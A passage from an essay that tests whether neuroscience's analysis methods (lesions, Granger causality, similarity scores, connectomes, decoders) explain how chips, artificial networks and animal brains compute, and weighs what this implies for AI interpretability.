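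Correlations between the chip's transistors also resembled those between neurons. In a sample of 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*, nearly every pair was very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. Yet the number switching at the same moment differed greatly from what independence predicts. Researchers often hope that this combination will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip's transistors produce it while interacting in a very simple way.

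Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within patches of the chip to imitate fMRI and other recordings that pool many neurons. The averages showed rhythms that differed from patch to patch and weakened with increasing frequency, roughly as they do in brains. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information moves, although some neuroscientists treat similar rhythms in the brain as clues to how its regions communicate.

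*Granger causality* is a method for estimating the direction of influence between regions. One model predicts region $Y$'s next values from $Y$'s own past, and a second also uses the past of another region $X$. If the second model predicts better, $X$ is said to Granger-cause $Y$. Applied to the regional averages, the method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic) and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result. But during *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and during *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. An analyst who did not already know how the chip worked could not have told which results were correct.

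The most ambitious analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* looks for a few patterns whose weighted sums approximately reproduce a large set of recordings:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \geq 0,\ H \geq 0$$

If each row of $X$ is one transistor's activity over time, the rows of $H$ are the shared patterns and $W$ records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Jonas and Kording used six patterns. One closely tracked the chip's clock, another tracked the opposite phase of the clock, and a third tracked the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

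This is the best result in the study, since all three signals are real and matter to the chip. But Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and they chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results. Someone without the list of known signals would have had six unexplained patterns. Even with the list, knowing that a chip keeps time and uses memory does not explain how it adds two numbers.

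The chip also resembles a brain in its weak pairwise correlations, regional rhythms and spread of frequencies, though it shares no interesting mechanism with one. These comparisons are looser than linear predictivity or RSA, which compare responses to the same inputs, but people find this sort of resemblance striking when they see it in a graph.

### Objections to the chip

Neuroscientists disagreed about the work from the start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at an early presentation told Jonas that they had had the same idea ten years before, and others called it an attack on a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain responds differently on different occasions, has spare circuits that compensate for damage, changes its own connections as it learns,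 and does a vast number of things in parallel. Evolution specialised it over millions of years. The 6502 is fixed hardware that a small team designed to run any program, one instruction at a time.

These differences weaken the lesion result more than the others. Every program on the 6502 uses the same adder, so the chip has no part specialised for *Donkey Kong* that damage could reveal. Brains do have specialised areas, and damage to brains also tends to have milder effects. Benster illustrates this in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* with an experiment on larval zebrafish. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity tracked the animal's swimming. The fish generally kept swimming, though in altered ways, and they swam more often after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming. Benster suggests that lesions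 may therefore teach more about brains than about chips. The example is not entirely encouraging, though, because the neurons' activity poorly predicted the effect of destroying them.

Other differences should have made the chip easier to analyse than a brain. Jonas and Kording note that it has one type of component instead of hundreds, only a few thousand components, no randomness, and nothing hidden from the experimenter. Granger causality and matrix factorisation also don't require that the system evolved. Anyone who expects such a method to succeed on brains after it failed on the chip should be able to name the property of brains that makes the difference. Specialisation and redundancy are plausible candidates in the case of lesions. It's harder to think of one for tuning curves, where the problem was that two things varied together during a game, which also happens in animal experiments.

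The chip experiment shows that these methods can fail even with complete, noiseless data, so more data alone will not fix them. It does not show that brains are beyond understanding. People do understand the 6502, and Jonas and Kording criticize neuroscientists for "the approaches they are currently taking", not for the limits of their abilities.

Another concern is that starting up a video game involves many operations at once, which makes it a poor experiment for isolating any of them. Jonas and Kording accept this. They could have written a program that made the chip repeat a single sum, and damaging individual transistors could then have shown which ones do the adding. They chose not to because no one can make an animal's brain perform only one computation. Their study is therefore a fair test of methods under the restrictions that neuroscientists face, but it is less informative about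 what an experimenter without those restrictions could learn about a chip.

In Benster's account, that experimenter could first vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it works, then do the same with a handful of transistors to find the logic gates, and with a slightly larger circuit to find an adder. Given the wiring diagram, the experimenter could assemble these pieces into the description that engineers use. *Where are the cores in this thing?* likewise holds that people can work out electronic circuits from recordings and a small set of principles, but that doing so for neural circuits is very difficult except in some simple cases. The procedure depends on knowing which components form a module. Benster observes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a hierarchy of this kind.

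Artificial networks fall between the two cases. An experimenter can set any unit to any value, as on the chip, so experiments need not be crude. But training does not label the parts, and units that work together as a module may be scattered, even across layers.

A better theory might also have helped. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for them. The main criticism in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) is that the study lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles", and it makes the same criticism of much current work on AI interpretability. It is probably right about what was missing, but a theory of the 6502 was available because people had designed the chip. For a brain or a trained network, researchers still have to develop the theory, and these methods were supposed to give them hints.

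### Artificial networks as a testing ground

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks as the test subject, which avoids much of the dispute over the chip. The units of these networks take weighted sums of many inputs and work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and training has adjusted them to do difficult tasks. A network is a valid test if it doesn't violate the tool's assumptions, even if it works differently from a brain. A good tool should reveal something about a brain and a network doing the same task, just as it should for two species that do the task in different ways. This criterion rules out some of the methods used on the chip, because most artificial networks have no rhythms or regional averages worth analysing.

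Nobody wrote down how trained networks work, so they lack the ground truth that the chip provides. Lindsay argues that this is partly an advantage, because analysts who know the answer can steer towards it without noticing (the 25 known signals may be an example). Analysts should instead test a result by using it to predict the outcome of a new experiment on the network, and then running the experiment.

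Lindsay would grade each attempt on four levels. At the first, the tool produces nothing interpretable. At the second, it produces an intuition too vague to act on. At the third, it produces a finding specific enough to suggest an experiment, and at the fourth, the experiment confirms the finding. For example, a network might learn to recognise handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and a tool might separate the network's activity into patterns that carry the digit and patterns that carry the noise. If the separation is real, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate.

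The scheme would catch many appealing but false explanations, though it would be easier to satisfy than Jonas and Kording's standard. "Breaking this transistor stops *Donkey Kong*" is a definite prediction that comes true every time, but it explains almost nothing about the chip. A finding also has to hold in cases unlike the ones that suggested it, such as a fourth game. In the digit example, deleting the noise patterns could raise accuracy without showing how the network tells a 3 from an 8.

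Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks that weaken a long-held assumption in neuroscience, that a neuron's sharp preference for one kind of stimulus is a sign that it matters for processing that stimulus. In these studies, the sharpness of units' preferences had much less to do with a network's performance than this assumes, and sometimes sharper preferences went with worse performance. A unit that is easy to describe may therefore explain little about what the network does.

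### Known networks in place of the brain

Researchers can test similarity scores in the same way. Different networks often predict real brain recordings almost equally well, which could mean either that they are equally good models or that the scores don't distinguish between them. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) separated these possibilities by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. If the method works, the network with the same design as this stand-in should score highest.

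Han and colleagues compared six network designs. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning that some of its activity feeds back into earlier processing steps, as in the visual cortex. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across patches of an image and within them. The stand-in usually had the same design and training images as one of the six but started from different random connections. For MLP-Mixer, they used an identical copy.

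Han and colleagues fitted ridge regressions from each candidate model's layers to each recorded unit, using 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, and compared the candidates' median correlations on held-out pictures. Conditions were far better than in any study of a brain, because the correct model was always among the candidates and the recordings had no noise and covered 3,000 units in each layer.

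For most layers, the correct design scored highest, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong design did. Some layers of ResNet18 matched the recurrent CORnet-S best, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who obtained this result from a brain area would have wrongly concluded that the area had recurrent connections. Researchers have used the better predictions of recurrent networks as part of the argument for recurrence in the visual system.

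CKA did better and ranked the right design first for every stand-in tested, though some wrong designs came close. The right design's lead became clearer when Han and colleagues included all the units of each layer instead of a sample. These results support using CKA when the true design is among the candidates, but for brains it presumably is not.

To measure how clearly a score singles out the right design, Han and colleagues defined an *identifiability index*:

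$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the matching design and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. If the right design scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is about 0.14. An index of 0 means that the right design does no better than the average wrong one. Because the index averages the wrong designs' scores, it can be positive even when the method identifies the wrong network. If the right design scores 0.8, one rival scores 0.82 and the other four score 0.5, the index rises to about 0.17, although the rival has the highest score.

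The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, which researchers often use when comparing models with the earliest visual areas. The texture set contained 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, so its size may explain some of the difference. The index also rose in deeper layers.

Researchers who compare networks with a brain usually care more about general principles than exact designs. They might ask, for example, whether the brain uses something like a transformer's attention, which lets each part of an image draw on any other part. Han and colleagues tested whether such comparisons can answer this kind of question, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers but leaving out the exact design of the network standing in for the brain. The two families' scores overlapped heavily. They did not differ significantly for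 six layers of the convolutional ResNet34 with regression, or for seven with CKA. A researcher who compared one good transformer with one mediocre convolutional network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Prediction scores may also have little room to improve. AlexNet predicted real recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different initial weights. If a network can't predict another network of the same design any better than it predicts a brain, a higher score is unlikely to show which of two designs is closer to the brain's.

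Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee is weaker when matches are inexact. In these tests, inexact matches sometimes failed to reveal even whether a network contains loops, and knowing that would be only a first step toward explaining how the network computes.

### A simulated fish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) answer part of the complaint that a chip is nothing like an animal. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, they study a computer simulation of a larval zebrafish, with a jointed body, simulated water, two cameras for eyes, and a neural circuit modelled on findings from real fish. When a striped pattern drifts past, the simulated fish swims and turns to follow it, as real larvae do.

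The task was to discover the rule by which the activity of 36 neural units at one moment leads to their activity at the next. Eight units in the early pretectum respond to motion in particular directions. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine signals from the two eyes, and these drive four command units that control swimming and turning. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded the fish under four combinations of inward and outward motion across the two eyes. They used three to develop models and held out the fourth.

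A language model wrote candidate models as short computer programs, and a search procedure repeatedly picked promising programs for it to revise. The search scored the programs only on how well they predicted activity over 256 time steps. On new recordings from the three familiar conditions, the best program had just over a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods, but it failed badly on the fourth condition.

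Lueckmann and colleagues then compared its connections with the true ones. They calculated how much a small change in each unit alters every unit one step later,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i(t+1)}{\partial a_j(t)}$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the activity of unit $j$ at time $t$, and averaged the result over 11 states of the circuit. The connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's table of $J_{ij}$ and the true one. In the real circuit, the late pretectum depends on the early pretectum. The program largely ignored that link and predicted the late pretectum from its own previous activity. Activity changes little from one millisecond to the next, so this works well until the fish sees something new.

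In a second search, the language model also received the circuit's wiring diagram. It learned which early units connect to which late ones, how the units divide into groups, which visual input drives each early unit, and that late units do not influence one another. It did not learn whether any connection was excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it was. The best programs from the two searches compare as follows, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1:

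| | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar conditions | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, held-out condition | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in response to an artificial pulse, fish at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The program with the wiring diagram recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the early and late pretectum, and the relative strengths of the connections. Some of its advantage on connectivity arose because the diagram specified which connections to leave out, but the diagram did not supply the signs or strengths. The connectivity test is also somewhat artificial, because it sets all 36 units to the same level, which may never happen in the fish. But the failure on the held-out condition doesn't depend on that test.

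In the search without wiring, the program that best predicted the familiar conditions was unusually bad at predicting the held-out one, so the table overstates how much the wiring typically reduced held-out error. Among the 50 highest-scoring programs from that search, the median held-out error was 0.008, far below the winner's 0.14 but still nearly thirty times the figure for programs with the wiring. These programs also had the wrong mechanism. Their connectivity was consistently wrong, with a median error of 7.58, against 0.34 for programs with the wiring.

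The right mechanism had a lower prediction error here, but only by 0.00001 to 0.00005, a difference that noise in real recordings would hide. With a badly chosen task, a wrong model can predict better than the right one. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit no visual input, so that it had to predict neural activity from past activity alone, it did worse than a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

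The fish result is encouraging evidence that people can recover mechanisms given the right constraints, and wiring diagrams of real brains are becoming available for small animals. But the fish is an easy case, with 36 units, no noise and complete recordings. A person can see from the successful program which group drives which, but the program is not fully transparent because it uses small trained networks to compute the response within each group.

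An artificial network comes with the equivalent of a full wiring diagram. But the fish's diagram helped because it ruled out so many possible influences, including all 576 of the late pretectal units on themselves and one another. In a large network where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, the diagram rules out very little, so a researcher with it is in much the same position as Jonas and Kording were with the complete wiring of the 6502.

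## How far neuroscience has got with real brains

If brain-likeness made systems interpretable, neuroscientists should understand some brains well by now. This test is a little unfair, because living brains are hard to record from, and some gaps in neuroscience come from that poor access rather than from how brains compute. Small animals reduce this problem, because researchers have mapped every neuron in a few of them and can switch individual neurons on and off.

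### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, laid out in much the same way in every animal. John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram, or *connectome*, in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing cells by hand through electron-microscope images. The diagram recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one cell releases a substance that affects another), 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly between cells (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

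In 1985, before the full diagram was published, Chalfie and colleagues used parts of it to work out how a touch makes the worm back away. They killed candidate neurons with a laser and observed what the worm could no longer do. Most of the nervous system has been harder to explain. Almost four decades after the diagram appeared, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) still described the functions of many neurons as unknown.

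A wiring diagram might at least predict what happens when a single neuron becomes active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), using 113 worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, or two thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. Only 6 per cent of the pairs met their strict criterion for a reliable response.

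Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons that responded strongly in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in the worm. But $R^2$ over all pairs was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

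One reason the worm's wiring does not fully predict how its neurons respond to each other is that they also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, molecules that drift to other cells. Mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this had fewer responding pairs of neurons, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. Signals also travel along chains of several neurons, so one neuron can affect another without connecting to it directly. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the head neurons into 20 communities based on the wiring and six based on the measured signals. The two groupings had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections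 to the rest of the nervous system.

Later work from the same laboratory found the wiring diagram much more informative. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a linear model that allowed connections only where the worm has synapses, and fitted their strengths to the recordings. On worms left out of the fitting, the model's agreement with the measured responses was 92 per cent of the agreement between animals. Models with scrambled wiring did far worse, and adding connections did not help.

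The wiring therefore strongly constrains the worm's activity, if recordings supply the connection strengths. It is less clear that this helps people understand the worm better. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the project, commented in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that only the model contains the information about where the causality comes from. He suggested checking the model against a part of the worm whose pathways are already known, such as the sensory system.

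Predicting activity over longer periods is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could forecast neural activity for about 20 seconds. Forecasting about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. They also describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation that connects 136 detailed model neurons to a body with 96 muscles and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. Its builders used a computer to search for synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity, because nobody has measured most of them. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) rightly classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of a whole nervous system.

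### The fly's wiring diagram

The adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The map comes with more than 8,400 labelled cell types and a prediction of the neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which gives a fair idea of whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

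In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain with very simple neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would drive motor neurons, and experiments on living flies supported these predictions. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (2026), Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues used a reconstruction of a full fly brain to trace how a touch on one part of the head leads to grooming aimed at that part.

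*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuits by combining their wiring with an assumption about their purpose. The team kept the measured connections and trained the remaining parameters until the model could detect motion. The model then predicted many of the responses of individual neurons. This is about the best case for a wiring diagram, since researchers already had a good idea what the circuit was for.

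Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested how much behaviour wiring could produce without any fitting. They simulated 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord, using the simple neurons and fixed parameters of the earlier whole-brain model. In a simulated body, the fly walked round obstacles and reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. It reached only 18 per cent when they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, and 2 per cent when they replayed the intact fly's leg commands with its senses switched off.

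The same model did less well on 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was known from experiments. Only seven met criteria that Minnick and colleagues had set in advance, and two of those seven steer the simulated body in the opposite direction to a real fly. Some failures have clear causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump drives the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through an electrical connection that the diagram leaves out. In the simulated centre for learning about smells, any odour activated 68 per cent of a class of neurons, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The simulation approached the real figure only after Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one group of synapses to 15 per cent of its original value.

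Realistic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg commands. The hybrid walked like a fly. Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because only the artificial network was trained. Shuffling a model's wiring shows whether its behaviour depends on that wiring. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, shuffling ruins navigation, so the wiring must contribute to it.

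### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

For the worm and the fly, researchers usually take the wiring from one animal and the activity from others. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes both in the same mouse. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films and other moving images, then mapped roughly a cubic millimetre of the tissue containing them, which held more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

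Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to test an old idea that neurons which respond to similar things tend to connect. They found this tendency within and between visual areas, even when they compared connected neurons with unconnected ones whose branches ran close together. This is a discovery about how cortex is organised, but a statistical tendency does not explain how the mouse recognises an object. Many inputs to the tissue also begin outside the mapped volume, and people had checked the computer's tracing for only a small share of the neurons.

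### Neurons that respond to combinations

Even complete recordings can be hard to interpret if each neuron responds to several things at once. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. A monkey saw two objects in sequence, then had either to judge whether a second sequence matched or to pick out the two objects in the right order, depending on the task. A neuron could therefore respond to the task type, the first object or the second object.

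Many neurons responded to combinations of task features. For example, a neuron might fire for a particular object only when that object came second and the monkey would have to recall it. Rigotti and colleagues call this *mixed selectivity*. When they removed each neuron's average preference for a feature such as the type of task, a decoder could still recover that feature from the whole population. Someone labelling neurons one by one would have missed that information.

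Such mixing has a use. Let $a$ be 1 if the monkey will have to recall the objects and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the first object was a flower and 0 otherwise. Suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold can do it. If either one alone pushes the sum over a threshold that zero does not exceed, both together must push it over as well. One extra neuron that responds to the combination solves the problem:

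$$a + b - 2ab$$

This equals 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. Unlike the rotated units that mixed danger with a red light, the $ab$ neuron adds something that no weighted sum of the original two can provide. Rigotti and colleagues found that the neurons' responses varied in fewer independent ways when the monkey made a mistake, which suggests the monkey needed this variety to do the task.

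Mixed selectivity, which also occurs in artificial networks, mainly makes single neurons hard to understand. Researchers often find simpler patterns across a population. But they need to know which variables to look for, and the experimenters in this case knew because they had designed the task. A neuron's role may also change with circumstances. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that some of the worm's neurons encode behaviour differently depending on the animal's state, so even in the worm, one fixed label per neuron is not enough.

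### Many circuits, one rhythm

Another obstacle is that knowing what a circuit does may not tell us how it works inside. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a circuit that moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order, and the muscles they control filter food.

They simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each neuron came in a few versions with different electrical properties, and each synapse could take one of five or six strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits. About a fifth produced a rhythm with the right order of firing. Some 450,000, or about 2 per cent of the total, also had timing within the range measured in real lobsters.

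Some of the circuits that passed had nearly identical rhythms but very different synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Someone who recorded only the rhythm could not have told which circuit produced it, and averaging the properties of several good circuits might not give another good one. Real animals vary too. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) found that the strongest connections in the fly brain were largely stable, but that connection strengths in general were "surprisingly variable within and across animals".

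All the simulated stomach circuits had the same pattern of which neurons inhibit which, and this pattern explains much of the order in which the neurons fire. A person can understand this higher-level explanation without knowing the strength of every connection. But the pattern is not enough to predict how a particular lobster's circuit will respond to a drug or a change of temperature, because circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently.

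### Circuits that people do understand

Research on the fly's sense of direction is among the clearest successes. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, watched a group of neurons in flies walking on a ball. The neurons form a ring in the centre of the brain, and one patch of the ring is active at a time. When the fly turns, the active patch moves round the ring like a compass needle, even in the dark.

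Theorists had long before proposed how such a compass could work, to explain neurons in rats that track the direction of the head. In their models, nearby neurons on a ring excite one another and inhibition suppresses the rest, so only one patch can stay active. Kim and colleagues (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017) tested this by using light to activate part of the ring far from the active patch. A new patch formed there and the old one went quiet, as the theory predicts.

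Two further groups of neurons move the patch when the fly turns. Each group copies the patch back onto the ring, shifted by a step, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If $\theta$ is the position of the patch, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the activities of the two groups, then roughly

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = k\,(r_+ - r_-)$$

with $k$ a constant. A turn makes one group more active than the other, which pushes the patch round at a speed that matches the turn. The wiring shows the shifted connections. Minnick and colleagues cite a model built from the catalogued cell types that reproduced the compass over a wide range of parameters, so in this case the explanation does not depend on knowing every strength. The wiring diagram does not settle everything, however. As Randi and colleagues note, connections in the compass change with experience, so a single diagram cannot show how they will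 change.

Early vision is another, less complete success. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, described neurons that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. They suggested that such a neuron adds up inputs from cells that each respond to one small round spot in a row of spots. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996), in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, cooled the cortex until it was largely inactive. The inputs still reaching a neuron from outside the cortex already favoured its preferred angle. Yet Olshausen and Field (2005), in *How close are we to understanding V1?*, estimated that neuroscientists understood only 10 to 20 per cent of how the primary visual cortex works under normal conditions. They argued that experimenters had recorded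 from an unrepresentative sample of neurons, and that models only partly predicted how even these neurons responded to natural scenes.

Neurons that track an animal's location are easy to describe but harder to explain. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported *place cells* in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting and colleagues, 2005) described *grid cells*, each of which fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner and colleagues, 2022) found that the combined activity of these cells stays on the surface of a doughnut shape, even when the rat is asleep, as a two-dimensional version of the compass theory predicts. How the rest of the brain uses these cells to choose a route is much less clear.

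All these neurons track something that an experimenter can measure from outside and describe with one or two numbers, such as an angle or a position. People had the concept before they found the neurons. In the fly's compass, the neurons also lie in a ring, so their layout matches the variable they track, and a theory of how such a circuit could work already existed. Nothing similar exists for suspicion or loyalty, which have no agreed scale and which no experimenter can set precisely. The successes are good evidence that people can understand parts of a brain, but they come disproportionately from parts with these advantages.

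### Decoding without explaining

Neuroscientists have built decoders, which are programs that recover what a person sees or hears from brain activity. In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed people stripes at eight different angles and trained a program to tell the angles apart from fMRI recordings. The program succeeded, although each measurement pooled activity over an area much larger than a cluster of neurons that prefer the same angle. Researchers disagreed about what signal the program was using, even though it worked. Freeman and colleagues (2011) argued in *Orientation decoding depends on maps, not columns* that it relied on a coarse pattern stretching across the visual cortex.

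Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, decoded the gist of stories people heard in a scanner. The researchers first recorded each person's brain activity during about 16 hours of stories, then used the recordings to build a model that predicts the brain's response to a given text. For a new story, a language model proposed possible next words, and the program kept the versions whose predicted responses best matched the recording. The output often had the right meaning in different words. Much of its fluency came from the language model, and the procedure doesn't show how a brain turns sound into meaning.

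A framework from the neuroscientist David Marr helps separate the two achievements. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain it with a cash register. At the highest level, the register adds. At the next, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows steps such as carrying. At the lowest, gears or circuits carry out those steps. Reading the total off the display recovers the result, as a decoder would, but doesn't reveal the steps or the gears.

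Decoding may still be enough for some purposes. A doctor who wants to restore speech to a paralysed patient needs accurate words more than a theory of language. But a decoder that worked on one kind of brain activity may fail on another, and it is hard to predict when it will fail without knowing the mechanism. Tang and colleagues found that people could defeat the decoder by doing another mental task, such as silently naming animals, while they listened.

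### The optimists' argument from brains

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), the AI safety researcher Quintin Pope draws a hopeful lesson from neuroscience's record. Pope asks readers to imagine that an alien hands them a collection of AI systems, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. Researchers have a few decades to study them with 1960s technology. They cannot copy, pause or rerun a system, and may insert at most ten electrodes, each much larger than the circuits it touches. Most people would expect little progress.

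Neuroscientists first studied brains under roughly these conditions. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and researchers have since found similar effects in every vertebrate tested. Pope also cites later results, including treatments for depression that stimulate chosen neurons, rough reconstructions of images from brain activity, and brain-based lie detection with reported accuracies of about 75 per cent. Pope argues that if researchers could do this much with brains, which did not evolve to be interpretable, engineers who aim for interpretability should be able to do better.

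Pope suggests several reasons why brains might be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size. Brains have sparse connections and specialised regions, and spreading a computation widely uses more energy. Some artificial networks are trained with dropout, which randomly silences a fraction of their units, say a tenth. A concept held by a single unit would then vanish a tenth of the time. A concept spread over three units would vanish only when all three were silenced, which happens $0.1^3$ of the time, or one time in a thousand, but each unit would be harder to label. Pope also concedes that publication bias and overselling make the brain results look better than they are.

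One commenter on the post objected that brains contain a great deal of redundancy because they must survive injury, which may be why a crude electrode works at all. Pope replied that artificial networks also train under random disturbance, and that it is possible to suppress particular brain functions, such as a conditioned fear. Another commenter worried that brain regions might not match human concepts closely enough. A region that almost matches the idea of reward is useful to an experimenter, but the mismatch could be disastrous for anyone relying on it to control a very capable AI. A third pointed out that a volunteer in a scanner can tell a few lies on request, which makes it easy to calibrate a lie detector, but that it was unclear how to get equally trustworthy examples from an AI.

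In a related discussion, a commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that brains are readable because their modules are in much the same places from one person to the next, and because a grown brain cannot move a function elsewhere to hide it. Artificial networks, by contrast, can develop the same function in different places each time they are trained. Another participant replied that a network can change its behaviour greatly by changing the strengths of its connections, even if the connections themselves are fixed, so fixed wiring may restrict brains less than it seems.

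Pope's argument is good evidence that crude tools can find useful ways to influence a complicated system. It is weaker evidence that we can understand the system's mechanisms, because Pope's definition of "interpretable" includes being able to change internal states and get a predictable effect on behaviour. Olds and Milner could make a rat press a lever without knowing how its brain calculates reward. The features that Pope and the commenters credit, such as sparse connections and consistent modules, are also features of layout and wiring, which linear predictivity and RSA do not measure.

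### Knowing a person and knowing a brain

People understand one another fairly well by reasoning about beliefs, wants and habits, which may lead them to expect brain-like systems to be understandable too. Someone who sees a colleague look at the clock, close a laptop and pick up a coat can predict that the colleague is going home. People made such predictions for thousands of years before anyone knew that neurons existed, and the predictions would work equally well if the colleague's head contained something else that produced the same behaviour.

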